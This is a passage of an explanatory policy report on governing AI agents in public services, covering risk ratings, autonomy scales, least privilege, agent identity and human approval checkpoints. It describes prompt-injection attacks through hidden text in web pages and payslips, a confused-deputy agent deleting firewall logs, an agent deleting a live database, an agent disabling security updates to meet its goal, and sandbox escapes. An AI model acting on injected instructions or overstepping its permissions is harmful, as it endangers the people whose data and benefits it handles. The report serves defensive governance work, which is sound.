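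*Singapore's agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026), a commentary aimed at Australian agencies, suggests internal uses such as coding support, content checking and searching an agency's own documents. According to Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026), Teo said Singapore's government would start with low-risk transactions and keep physical service points as an option. This approach reaches the public sooner, but people can use a service point if the agent fails them.

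Whether a task is internal is only a rough guide to its risk. The Replit agent that deleted a live database was doing internal work, and an agent that runs a payroll could leave thousands of employees unpaid. An agent that answers the public's questions about library opening hours is less dangerous than either. With internal work, staff can spot and report errors more easily than a benefit claimant can, but an office should still rate the risk of each task.

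### Ratings are judgements

Two careful officials could fill in the table above differently. One might rate the scheduler's access to calendars as low because colleagues can already see them, and the other as high because some entries mention medical appointments. A likelihood score of 4 is also open to interpretation unless the office defines it, for example as once in every thousand cases. An official who wants the project to go ahead can also find reasons to lower the score to 3.

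The written reason is more useful than the rating, because a colleague can challenge it. Khoo and colleagues give database deletion a likelihood score of 4 and cite the Replit incident as evidence. An office could also have two people rate each task separately, then compare their ratings with what happens once the agent is running. If the agent fails far more often than predicted, the office should correct its other ratings too.

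### Harmless steps can combine

If an agent can read an inbox, look things up on the web and send messages, a stranger can hide an instruction on a web page that makes the agent send out the contents of the inbox. Someone who rated each ability separately might find nothing alarming, because each is ordinary. Khoo and colleagues list such combinations among the risks likely to remain after an organisation has applied its controls.

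The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. A risk rating of that tool alone would have been low, and it would have been correct at the time.

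An office can respond by rating whole workflows and rating them again when anything changes. IMDA suggests "taint tracing", or mapping every route that untrusted information can take through the system. In the inbox example, the map would show a path from the open web to outgoing mail, which the office could cut by letting the agent draft messages but not send them. Mapping works well for a few known connections but is much harder with a computer-use agent, which can create new paths whenever it opens a new page.

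### What easy tasks can teach

Starting with easy tasks may also mislead, since good results on them are weak evidence about harder ones. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that an agent's record on short applications may overstate how well it will handle even the first questions of long ones.

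An office can use easy tasks to learn how to set permissions, read the logs, shut an agent down and find out what it costs, and those lessons carry over to harder work. To learn about the harder work itself, the office can pick a task that is difficult but has little impact. For example, it could give an agent copies of past rent applications, with names removed, and compare its assessments with those of experienced caseworkers, without sending anything to anyone. This task would be high on complexity but low on nearly every factor that affects impact. Starting with low-impact tasks is therefore better advice than starting with easy ones, although the two are often confused.

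### Accepting the risk that remains

No choice of task removes all the risk. IMDA calls the risk that remains after safeguards "residual risk" and says the organisation must decide whether it can tolerate that risk. Khoo and colleagues say that an organisation that can't tolerate it needs further measures.

Suppose an office handles 10,000 rent applications a year and, even with every safeguard in place, the agent puts unneeded medical details into one in 500. That affects 20 people a year. Somebody with authority has to decide whether this is acceptable, and it helps to record who decided, on what evidence, and what number would make them stop using the agent. The office receives the savings while the applicants bear the harm, so the risk the office is willing to take is a poor guide to what the applicants would accept.

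Refusing to use an agent also has downsides. GovInsider's *Clearing the air about agentic AI in government* describes a GovTech primer which suggests that agents could handle routine requests and free officers for complicated cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 eligible people a year give up on the rent form and an agent would help half of them finish. Refusing to use the agent then leaves 150 of them without support. A disclosed diagnosis and unpaid rent are different kinds of harm, but a full comparison includes both the agent's errors and the harm of going without it.

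The Australian commentary makes a related criticism, that IMDA's framework covers risk well but public value less fully. It recommends that agencies define the benefit they expect from an agent, such as a smaller backlog, and then measure it. Targets for using agents, like the UAE's, could make it easier for agencies to skip that step.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, since doing so may carry less risk than giving them to an agent. For example, if the tax authority already has a record of an applicant's wages, the welfare office may be able to stop asking for her payslips instead of having an agent collect them.

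## How are limits on an agent's autonomy set and enforced?

Once an office has chosen a task for an agent, it has to decide how much the agent may do without asking anyone, and then make sure the agent cannot do more. Scales of autonomy can help with the decision. Enforcement is mostly computer security, and much of it would be familiar to anyone who has managed staff passwords.

### Scales of autonomy

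Engineers graded automation by level long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. The car industry has a similar scale for self-driving.

For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. IMDA cites their work but uses four levels of human involvement, which match the five only roughly:

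| User's role in Feng and colleagues' scale | How the work is divided | Nearest IMDA level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A person approves every action |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | A person approves significant steps and can take over |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | None |
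| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | A person approves only critical steps or failures |
| Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can watch and switch it off | Nobody approves, though someone may audit the actions later |

Suppose the rent-support agent finds that an applicant could claim either of two benefits. If the caseworker is a consultant, the agent asks her which would suit the family better. If she is an approver, the agent picks one, completes the form and asks her to confirm it.

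IMDA's levels mainly measure how often a person must approve what the agent does. Feng and colleagues measure how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. They treat this as a choice separate from the agent's capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised all day.

Both scales leave out the range of actions an agent can take, so *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) pairs the five levels with a separate scale for it. The paper also points out that who approved an action doesn't affect whether it can be undone. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a payment to the wrong landlord any easier to recover.

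Feng and colleagues also count another AI agent as a possible "user", so the approver in a chain of agents might be software. An office that reads "user as approver" in a product description should therefore check that a person is involved. Neither scale includes a role for the applicant when the caseworker is the user, although the applicant has the most to lose.

The labels can also mislead, because two vendors could use the same word for nearly opposite products. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, includes one in which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

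Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool that can change a database would invalidate its certificate. To find an agent's level, a tester would run it alone and then gradually add human help until it passed a chosen score. The proposed test does not clearly separate agents that need help because their developers made them ask for it from agents that need help because they are bad at the task. This distinction matters because a bad agent that never asks for help is much more dangerous than a good one that always asks.

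### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. IMDA's example is a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has up-to-date software documentation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give examples of too much access, such as a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

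An agent with too much access is dangerous even when it does exactly what it is told. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent write access across its file system to install software updates. An employee outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee does not have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", a trusted system that someone with less access uses to do what they could not do themselves. If the company had limited the agent to the folders where software is installed, it could not have deleted the logs.

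Outsiders can also try to control an agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in the material it reads. A language model receives both its instructions and that material as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. IMDA reports that in Singapore's trial, instructions in a chatbot's replies could send the agent testing it to arbitrary web addresses. Developers cannot yet prevent every such attack, so an office using an agent has to assume that some will succeed and limit what the agent can do when one does.

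Access should also be limited in time. In another of the agencies' scenarios, the system checks a customer support agent's permissions only when the agent starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permissions at each request and using credentials that expire when the job ends.

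### Procedures, networks, rate limits and shutdown

**Fixed procedures.** An office can build the order of steps into the software, so that the model does the work within each step but cannot skip or reorder steps. OCBC, a Singapore bank, does this at its private banking subsidiary, where agents draft memos on how customers acquired their wealth. According to IMDA, each agent has a narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. Staff validate the result. A fixed procedure does not make any single step more accurate, and it handles unusual cases badly. Steps for reading payslips may not work for an applicant paid in cash by three employers, so the procedure needs a point where the agent stops and passes the case to a caseworker.

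An organization can run an agent in an isolated environment, or let it reach only an approved list of websites and servers. The drug company MSD similarly restricts agents built into other companies' software. By default, they can act only within their own vendor's system, because the vendor is unlikely to have tested everything they might do across MSD's other systems. These barriers need maintenance. An outdated list may include a site that has changed hands, and an isolated environment may have gaps, as the escapes in 2026 showed.

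Rate limits cap how often an agent can use a tool. Suppose a faulty agent sends a mistaken refusal letter every second and a caseworker notices after half an hour. Without a limit, 1,800 families receive the letter, but with a limit of 20 letters an hour, at most 20 do. An office that sends 15 letters in its busiest hour would lose almost nothing by setting this limit, and an agent hitting it would alert staff that something was wrong.

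A user can control an agent at Feng and colleagues' observer level only by switching it off. Besides shutdown, IMDA recommends gentler options, such as pausing an agent until someone has looked at an alert. It also recommends refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached.

An off-switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agent in the Australian gym case could not reverse its removal of another customer from the waitlist, so switching it off would not have restored the customer's place. The office also needs to cancel the agent's credentials and stop any other agents it has started, because the work may otherwise continue after the agent is switched off.

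### Why system rules are safer than prompts

An office that does not want its agent to send letters can instruct the agent not to, or remove its access to the letter system. IMDA prefers the second approach, especially for risky actions, and version 1.5 of its framework added advice on choosing between the two.

An instruction in a prompt can influence a model's actions but can't block them. Hidden text in an uploaded document may override the instruction, and the model may lose track of it during a long task. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such instructions. Different teams also tend to write them differently, so two agents with the same job can end up with different limits. If the office instead removes the agent's access to the letter system, that system will reject any letter the model tries to send.

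Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, uses this approach extensively in its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference codes, so an attacker who manipulated the agent would find no bank details in its memory. This is a much stronger protection than telling a model to keep salaries confidential. However, a limit on the total would not by itself catch a payment to the wrong employee if the total stayed within the limit.

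System rules can enforce only what someone can define in advance. The rent-support agent must never promise a decision, but it is very hard to write a fixed rule against this. A filter that blocks the word "approved" would stop "we have not yet approved your claim" and miss "you have nothing to worry about". A second model could judge the meaning of each letter better, and IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can be the most effective option for risks of this kind, such as harmful content. Model-based safeguards also make mistakes, so IMDA advises adding more monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

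The two kinds of control can work together. A system rule can hold every letter until the second model has checked it, so the first model can't skip the check, even though the check itself is imperfect.

Prompts can still improve an agent's ordinary behaviour. When the agent in Singapore's trial put unneeded personal details into application forms, the testers read its recorded reasoning and found that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given. A clearer instruction might correct that. But if the form never requires a hospital letter, it would be safer not to give the agent the letter.

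### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore software company, uses an agent to handle its staff's IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos used the scores to sort the request types into three tiers.

About 60% of requests are in Tier 1, which includes password resets, access requests and questions about a request's status. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the employee who asked for help accepts it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the problem is solved. It also records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly.

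Tier 2 covers about 30% of requests, such as finding out why a connection between two systems has failed. The agent reads the logs, queries the systems involved, identifies the likely cause and writes up a proposed fix. It can't apply the fix until a qualified engineer approves it.

The agent does not handle the remaining 10% of requests, in Tier 3, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems. Dayos says it may let the agent take on some of them once safeguards have improved.

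Setting an agent's autonomy separately for each request is practical because the company doesn't have to decide whether the agent as a whole is trustworthy. If the company receives 1,000 requests a month, engineers don't have to handle about 600 of them and still control the 100 that could do the most damage.

Some of the boundaries are unclear. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but an employee who had access to the wrong folder for a week may have copied everything in it. "Permission modifications" are in Tier 3, so the company must also have some way to distinguish them from ordinary access requests. Password resets carry a similar risk because the person who confirms that the reset worked could be an impostor.

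The audit is a fairly weak safeguard against rare errors. Suppose the agent handles 300 Tier 1 requests between audits and gets five of them wrong, and the reviewer checks a random one in ten. The reviewer has about a 41% chance of seeing any of the five errors. An office could improve on this by also checking every request with a low confidence score, although wrong answers can receive high scores too.

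Dayos set the tiers by type of request, but the agent reads each request and judges its urgency and complexity, so it might mistake a security change for a routine access request and act without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should determine when an action needs approval. The safest way to do this is to attach the limit to the action. An agent without credentials for changing security settings can't change them, however it labels the request.

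Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study includes no error rate and no figure for how often employees or engineers reject the agent's proposals. It shows that a company can run an agent with tiered limits, but is only weak evidence that Dayos chose the right limits.

### Identity and delegation

To enforce any of these limits, a system has to identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. If five agents share one password, nobody can later tell which of them changed a file, and an attacker who steals the password can pose as all five.

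IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. A central system should issue and track these identities. Each should be linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department that is accountable for it. The link to a person is the most useful, because a supervising agent also needs a supervisor, and a department's name is little help in an emergency unless it leads to someone who can switch the agent off.

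An agent that works for a person should not have wider permissions than that person. IMDA also recommends that permissions expire, that agents be unable to pass them on, and that the system record each delegation. The agent's permissions should be the overlap between what the user may do, what the office allows that kind of agent to do, and what the task requires.

Suppose a housing officer asks an agent to check the income in one rent application. The agent then starts a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of its work, to read the payslips. Their permissions might look like this:

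| | Officer | Agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | Reads and edits 400 | Reads one | Reads three payslips from that file |
| Tax records | Reads those of her 400 applicants | Reads one applicant's | None |
| Other actions | Sends letters; approves payments up to $2,000 | Writes a draft note for the officer | Returns a monthly wage |
| Duration | As long as she has the job | Two hours | Ten minutes |

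If the officer isn't allowed to see health records, the agent can't see them while working for her, even if other officers use the same agent for disability claims. The agent must also stay within the limits the office sets for agents. The officer can approve payments, but the office doesn't let agents do so, even at her request.

Suppose one of the payslips contains hidden text telling the reader to email the whole case file to a stranger. The sub-agent may well be fooled, but its narrow permissions keep it from sending the file, because it has no email tool and has never seen the rest of the file. If the system lets it return only a number, it also can't pass the hidden instruction on to the main agent. It can still return the wrong wage, and the applicant could lose her rent support as a result, so the main agent should compare the figure with the tax record.

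Delegating work to a sub-agent seems to conflict with the advice that agents should be unable to pass on their permissions. One solution is for the agent to request a new, narrower credential for the sub-agent, which the central system issues and records, so that the agent never hands over its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend something similar, with an expiry time on each delegation and a record of the whole chain of delegations. They also say that agents should never be able to change their own permissions. A record of the chain shows who authorised what, but does not settle who is legally responsible for any harm.

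### Why existing login systems fit badly

Most login systems are designed for one person signing in with a fixed set of permissions. An agent may serve many people, and the access it needs can change from task to task.

Suppose 50 officers share an agent. If the agent has its own account with access to all their cases, any officer can use it to read a colleague's files. If it uses each officer's login, the records will show that officer doing everything the agent did. Both problems get worse when the agent uses sub-agents.

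Agents can also switch between working for someone and working alone. The rent-support agent might look for missing payslips every night on the office's authority, then answer an officer's question in the morning on her authority. The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity* reports that current models of identity cannot track this switch. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account without revealing the password.

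New standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026). A practice guide is to follow. On 17 February, NIST launched an agent standards initiative covering open protocols and research on security and identity. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes the foundation's reply to a separate NIST request for information about securing agents.

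*OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to state their identity when they log in. It is a personal draft with no formal standing, and its expiry date was 27 September 2026. An office buying an agent now can use established standards to limit the agent's access, but it will probably have to design its own way to record a chain of delegation.

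In a debate in Singapore's Parliament on 4 November 2026, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national identity system for agents, with a registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and what it may do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but did not commit the government to a national registry. She said the government would work with industry and emerging standards, then assess whether the country needs one.

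Lau described several projects under way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system with banks and AI companies that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is working with Google, Cloudflare and others to find out whether the internet's domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, could also identify agents. GovTech is building an internal registry of government agents and the officers responsible for them.

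A national registry would be most useful when agents from different organisations deal with each other. For example, a landlord's agent could check that the agent asking for a tenant's rent history belongs to the welfare office. But a verified identity is not evidence of good behaviour. The welfare office's agent could be tricked by a hidden instruction and still pass the check, so the landlord's system would need its own limits on what information it gives out.

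### What the security agencies recommend

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on adopting agents carefully on 1 May. The guidance treats agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity because they run on the same computers and networks as other software, so organisations can apply many controls they already know, such as strict access management and incident response plans.

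The agencies also recommend separating duties. One agent might read documents without being able to change anything, while another makes changes but never sees the original documents. In the welfare office, a hidden instruction in a payslip would then have to get through the reading agent before it could affect the case file. This is a sensible precaution, provided the agents exchange data in a strict format. If the reading agent can send free text to the other agent, it can pass the instruction along.

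The agencies suggest that several agents approve each action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve each action with high stakes. Approval by several agents adds less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three agents misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were independent, one harmful request in 1,000 would get past all three. If the agents run on the same model, they may well miss the same requests, and close to one in ten could get through.

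Some of the advice deals with agents that pursue a goal too literally. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates, because they require a restart. The office could tell the agent not to do this, but denying it access to the update settings would be better, since there may be other ways to keep the server running that nobody has thought to forbid.

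Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has issued its own voluntary guidance for the people who own and run AI systems. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the agency released the final version on 17 June, after a public consultation in 2025. The guidance supplements the general guidelines of 2024, which cover the security of an AI system throughout its life, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA refers readers to the draft version for a longer list of controls and instructions on taint tracing.

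Organisations can choose among the measures in the addendum. An office that lets an agent see applicants' incomes goes beyond the joint guidance's advice on suitable tasks, but it can still use the technical measures in both documents.

The joint guidance lists dozens of practices without estimating how much each one reduces risk. A small office can't adopt them all, but it could reasonably start by removing access the agent doesn't need, which costs little and protects against many kinds of failure, including ones nobody has predicted. Monitoring tools and extra agents that check the first one cost more, and they must detect a problem before they can help.

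### What tight limits cost

An agent with very little access may be safe but useless. Stability Solutions, a company in the US and Singapore, runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much information as possible. If its engineers plan an upgrade on the day of a marketing event, the agents can warn them about the clash. Under strict least privilege, the engineering agent would have access only to what its own work requires, so it would not see the marketing calendar and would miss the clash.

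Stability is much stricter with Howard, an agent that talks to outsiders. According to IMDA, Howard has its own limited set of data, and employees read messages from outsiders before the agent receives them. This should stop many attacks, but a person has to be available whenever someone wants to talk to the agent. The company expects to drop this check as Howard improves. The limit on data also has a weakness, because Stability's internal agents choose what Howard may know and so a model has to judge what is sensitive.

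Strict limits can also discourage people from using the approved tools. GovTech gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025, at first only for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. When it later began to allow approved connections, developers had to set up complicated local environments to use them. GovTech has since removed that requirement where it can, relying instead on isolated environments built into the coding tools. If it had kept the requirement, some developers might have looked for a way around it, which would have left little protection.

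The same change let developers' agents run some commands without asking for approval each time, which suggests that an office can recover some of the lost usefulness by tightening the limits on what an agent can reach and then letting it do more without approval. Suppose an agent needs 40 actions to check an application, and an officer takes 15 seconds to approve each one. She spends ten minutes on approvals, perhaps as long as she would take to check the application herself. If 36 of the actions take place in an isolated environment where they can do no harm, she approves only the other four, which takes a minute.

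To save effort, MSD gives simpler agents a quick review and requires a full assessment or a review by its technical architects for those with more freedom. The company has about 75,000 employees, so a full review of every small agent would probably create a long queue. For the most autonomous agents, MSD is building a system that enforces its policies while they run, and it won't enable those agents until the system is in place.

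None of these organisations reports how much useful work or how many incidents its limits prevented. An office could begin to find out by recording each request its systems refuse. Suppose the rent-support agent is refused 200 times in a month, and staff find that 150 of the requests were for the second page of a payslip. The office should then let the agent read that page. The other 50 might include an attempt to open a stranger's file, which would be a good reason to keep the other limits. The record would miss tasks the agent never attempted because it had no suitable tool, so the office would also need to ask caseworkers what they still do by hand.

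## Does human approval work as a safeguard?

Even an agent with narrow permissions can do things its deployer would want a person to see first, such as sending a refusal letter. The usual solution is a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves. Checkpoints stop some mistakes, but people tend to approve most of what an agent puts in front of them, including dangerous actions. A few well-chosen checkpoints are probably worth having if reviewers get enough time for each, but requiring approval for every action mostly isn't worthwhile.

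### Choosing the checkpoints

IMDA recommends requiring approval for four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message.
- **Unusual behaviour**, as when an agent opens a database outside its job or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
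- **Actions the user has chosen**, such as any purchase above a certain amount.

An office can list payments and letters in advance as actions that need human approval, and build the pause into the tool that sends them. Unusual behaviour is harder to hold for approval, because software has to detect it before anyone can review it.

IMDA advises keeping each approval request short and clear, with a note of the risk or a confidence score instead of long logs. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but a reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan, and the office can require the reviewer to give a written justification for a high-risk action.

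Short approval requests can leave out the information a reviewer needs to catch an error. Suppose the rent-support agent again mistakes a monthly wage for a weekly one and requests approval to refuse the claim. A caseworker who sees only "income above ceiling, confidence 94%" cannot spot the error. If the request shows the payslip beside the calculated income, she can spot the error in seconds.

### Tencent's CodeBuddy

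Tencent, the Chinese technology company that owns WeChat, uses checkpoints in CodeBuddy, an agent that helps its engineers plan, write, test and deploy code. IMDA's case study gives the default rules:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files and folder listings | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Running shell commands, which control the computer directly | Approval, which then lasts permanently for that project or command |
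| Fetching material from the web | Approval |
| Using outside tools through the Model Context Protocol | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new server first connects |

Users and organisations can change these defaults for each project. They might allow routine edits without approval in a prototype that has no live passwords, but require approval more often in a project with access to customer data.

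When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it adds an explanation in plain language, which helps someone who can't read the command judge whether it makes sense. In Tencent's example, the command copies a database. According to the explanation, CodeBuddy will make a compressed backup, save it in a named folder and leave the original unchanged. The explanation also describes the command as "a read-only operation", but the command creates a second copy of everything in the database, which someone has to protect if it includes customers' addresses.

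Shell commands are among the most powerful things CodeBuddy can do, yet approval for them can be permanent, while approval for an edit expires with the session. Tencent compensates by monitoring commands for signs of tampering. For example, if a developer has approved a type of command that fetches documentation from a website, and a later version fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

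The design is sensible, but it works only when the monitoring detects a problem. The case study contains no results, so other organisations can't tell from it how many harmful commands the checkpoints stop or whether engineers read the explanations.

### 8,000 requests a day

Suppose an organisation runs 200 agents and each takes 40 actions a day. If a person has to approve every action, there are 8,000 requests a day, and at 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 67 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight people. If the agents refer only 5% of their actions, there are 400 requests, which take about 3.3 hours to review. These figures are illustrative.

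The office could use some of the saved time for better reviews. Thirty seconds is rarely enough to compare a payslip with a tax record. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 400 requests, they would need about 33 hours, which is about half the time it takes to give every request thirty seconds.

The 5% still has to include the actions most likely to cause harm. Suppose eight of the 8,000 actions would cause harm. If the agents referred 5% at random, reviewers would have about a 66% chance of seeing none of the eight. Referring every payment and refusal letter would work much better, provided that these cause most of the harm.

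Irreversible actions may be quite rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents running on the company's models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, only 64 of the 8,000 actions would need approval for being irreversible. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a change. The share of irreversible actions would be much higher for an agent that sends messages to benefit claimants all day.

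### Do reviewers notice dangerous requests?

Automation bias is people's tendency to over-trust automated systems, especially ones that have worked well before. Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people who have seen too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment relevant to both.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

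Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through.

Fatigue can explain only part of this. Even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so sending fewer requests would not be enough by itself. The decline may also be partly because people who approve without reading get through requests faster, which makes them more likely to reach the fiftieth.

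Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study while announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for many users. Employees in a real workplace may well do better than the testers, who had no code or data of their own at risk and some of whom may have cared mainly about finishing a paid task. But even if careful employees caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

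### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless. But about 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which suggests impatience.

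The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to think about than a single command because it describes the whole job before the work starts. Ant International, a payments company, is trying a similar approach with its own agents. Employees describe a task in ordinary language and confirm the procedure before the software turns it into code. People clearly pay more attention to plans, but many of the rejections may reflect a preference for another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch.

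Experienced Claude Code users are more likely to let the agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

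That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions aren't always a form of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in about 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had received enough help to carry on alone. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching while there is still time to stop the action. An engineer may have several minutes to stop a long coding job, but a caseworker can't interrupt a letter that the agent sends in under a second.

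People were also less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic estimated that a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A model classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it would prefer this approach, but the experiment and the arithmetic also support it. Regulators will find it harder to decide what counts as being able to intervene, because an employee who has a stop button but must watch 200 agents may not qualify.

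### Green's critique

Governments relied on human oversight before language-model agents existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and argues that there are two major flaws in them.

Policies that require a person to check an algorithm's results have two flaws. First, people are generally unable to do this job. They defer to algorithms that are wrong, and when they do override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Second, and as a result, the promise of a human check can make a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it. The agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility, and the front-line official may end up with the blame.

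Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. A welfare office could meet the evidence requirement by planting mistakes in a few hundred old applications and counting how many its caseworkers found. If they found 30%, the office could still propose using the agent, but it could no longer reassure applicants by saying that a person checks every form.

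Green's evidence comes mostly from algorithms that advise officials, for example by predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Some of an agent's requests are much easier to check, such as whether a bank account number matches the one on a tenancy agreement. His argument therefore applies better to judgements about eligibility than to simple comparisons. A heavy workload makes both kinds of check harder. Green points out in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Agents can add to this workload much faster than people can.

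### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, so the requirement could cover a more powerful version of the rent-support agent. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate, to do the following:

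- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Without that authority, a junior caseworker may notice that a refusal is wrong but be unable to stop it.

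Article 14's provision on automation bias is rather weak. It concerns whether overseers can remain aware of the bias, but someone who knows about it can still approve a dangerous request when tired. A provider might try to comply by displaying a warning that users would soon learn to ignore. The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, according to *Article 14*, a page on the provision. Authorities in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second reviewer helps, but not enough to make a poor process reliable. If two people each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch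 about 25%. They would catch fewer if the same convincing photograph fooled both.

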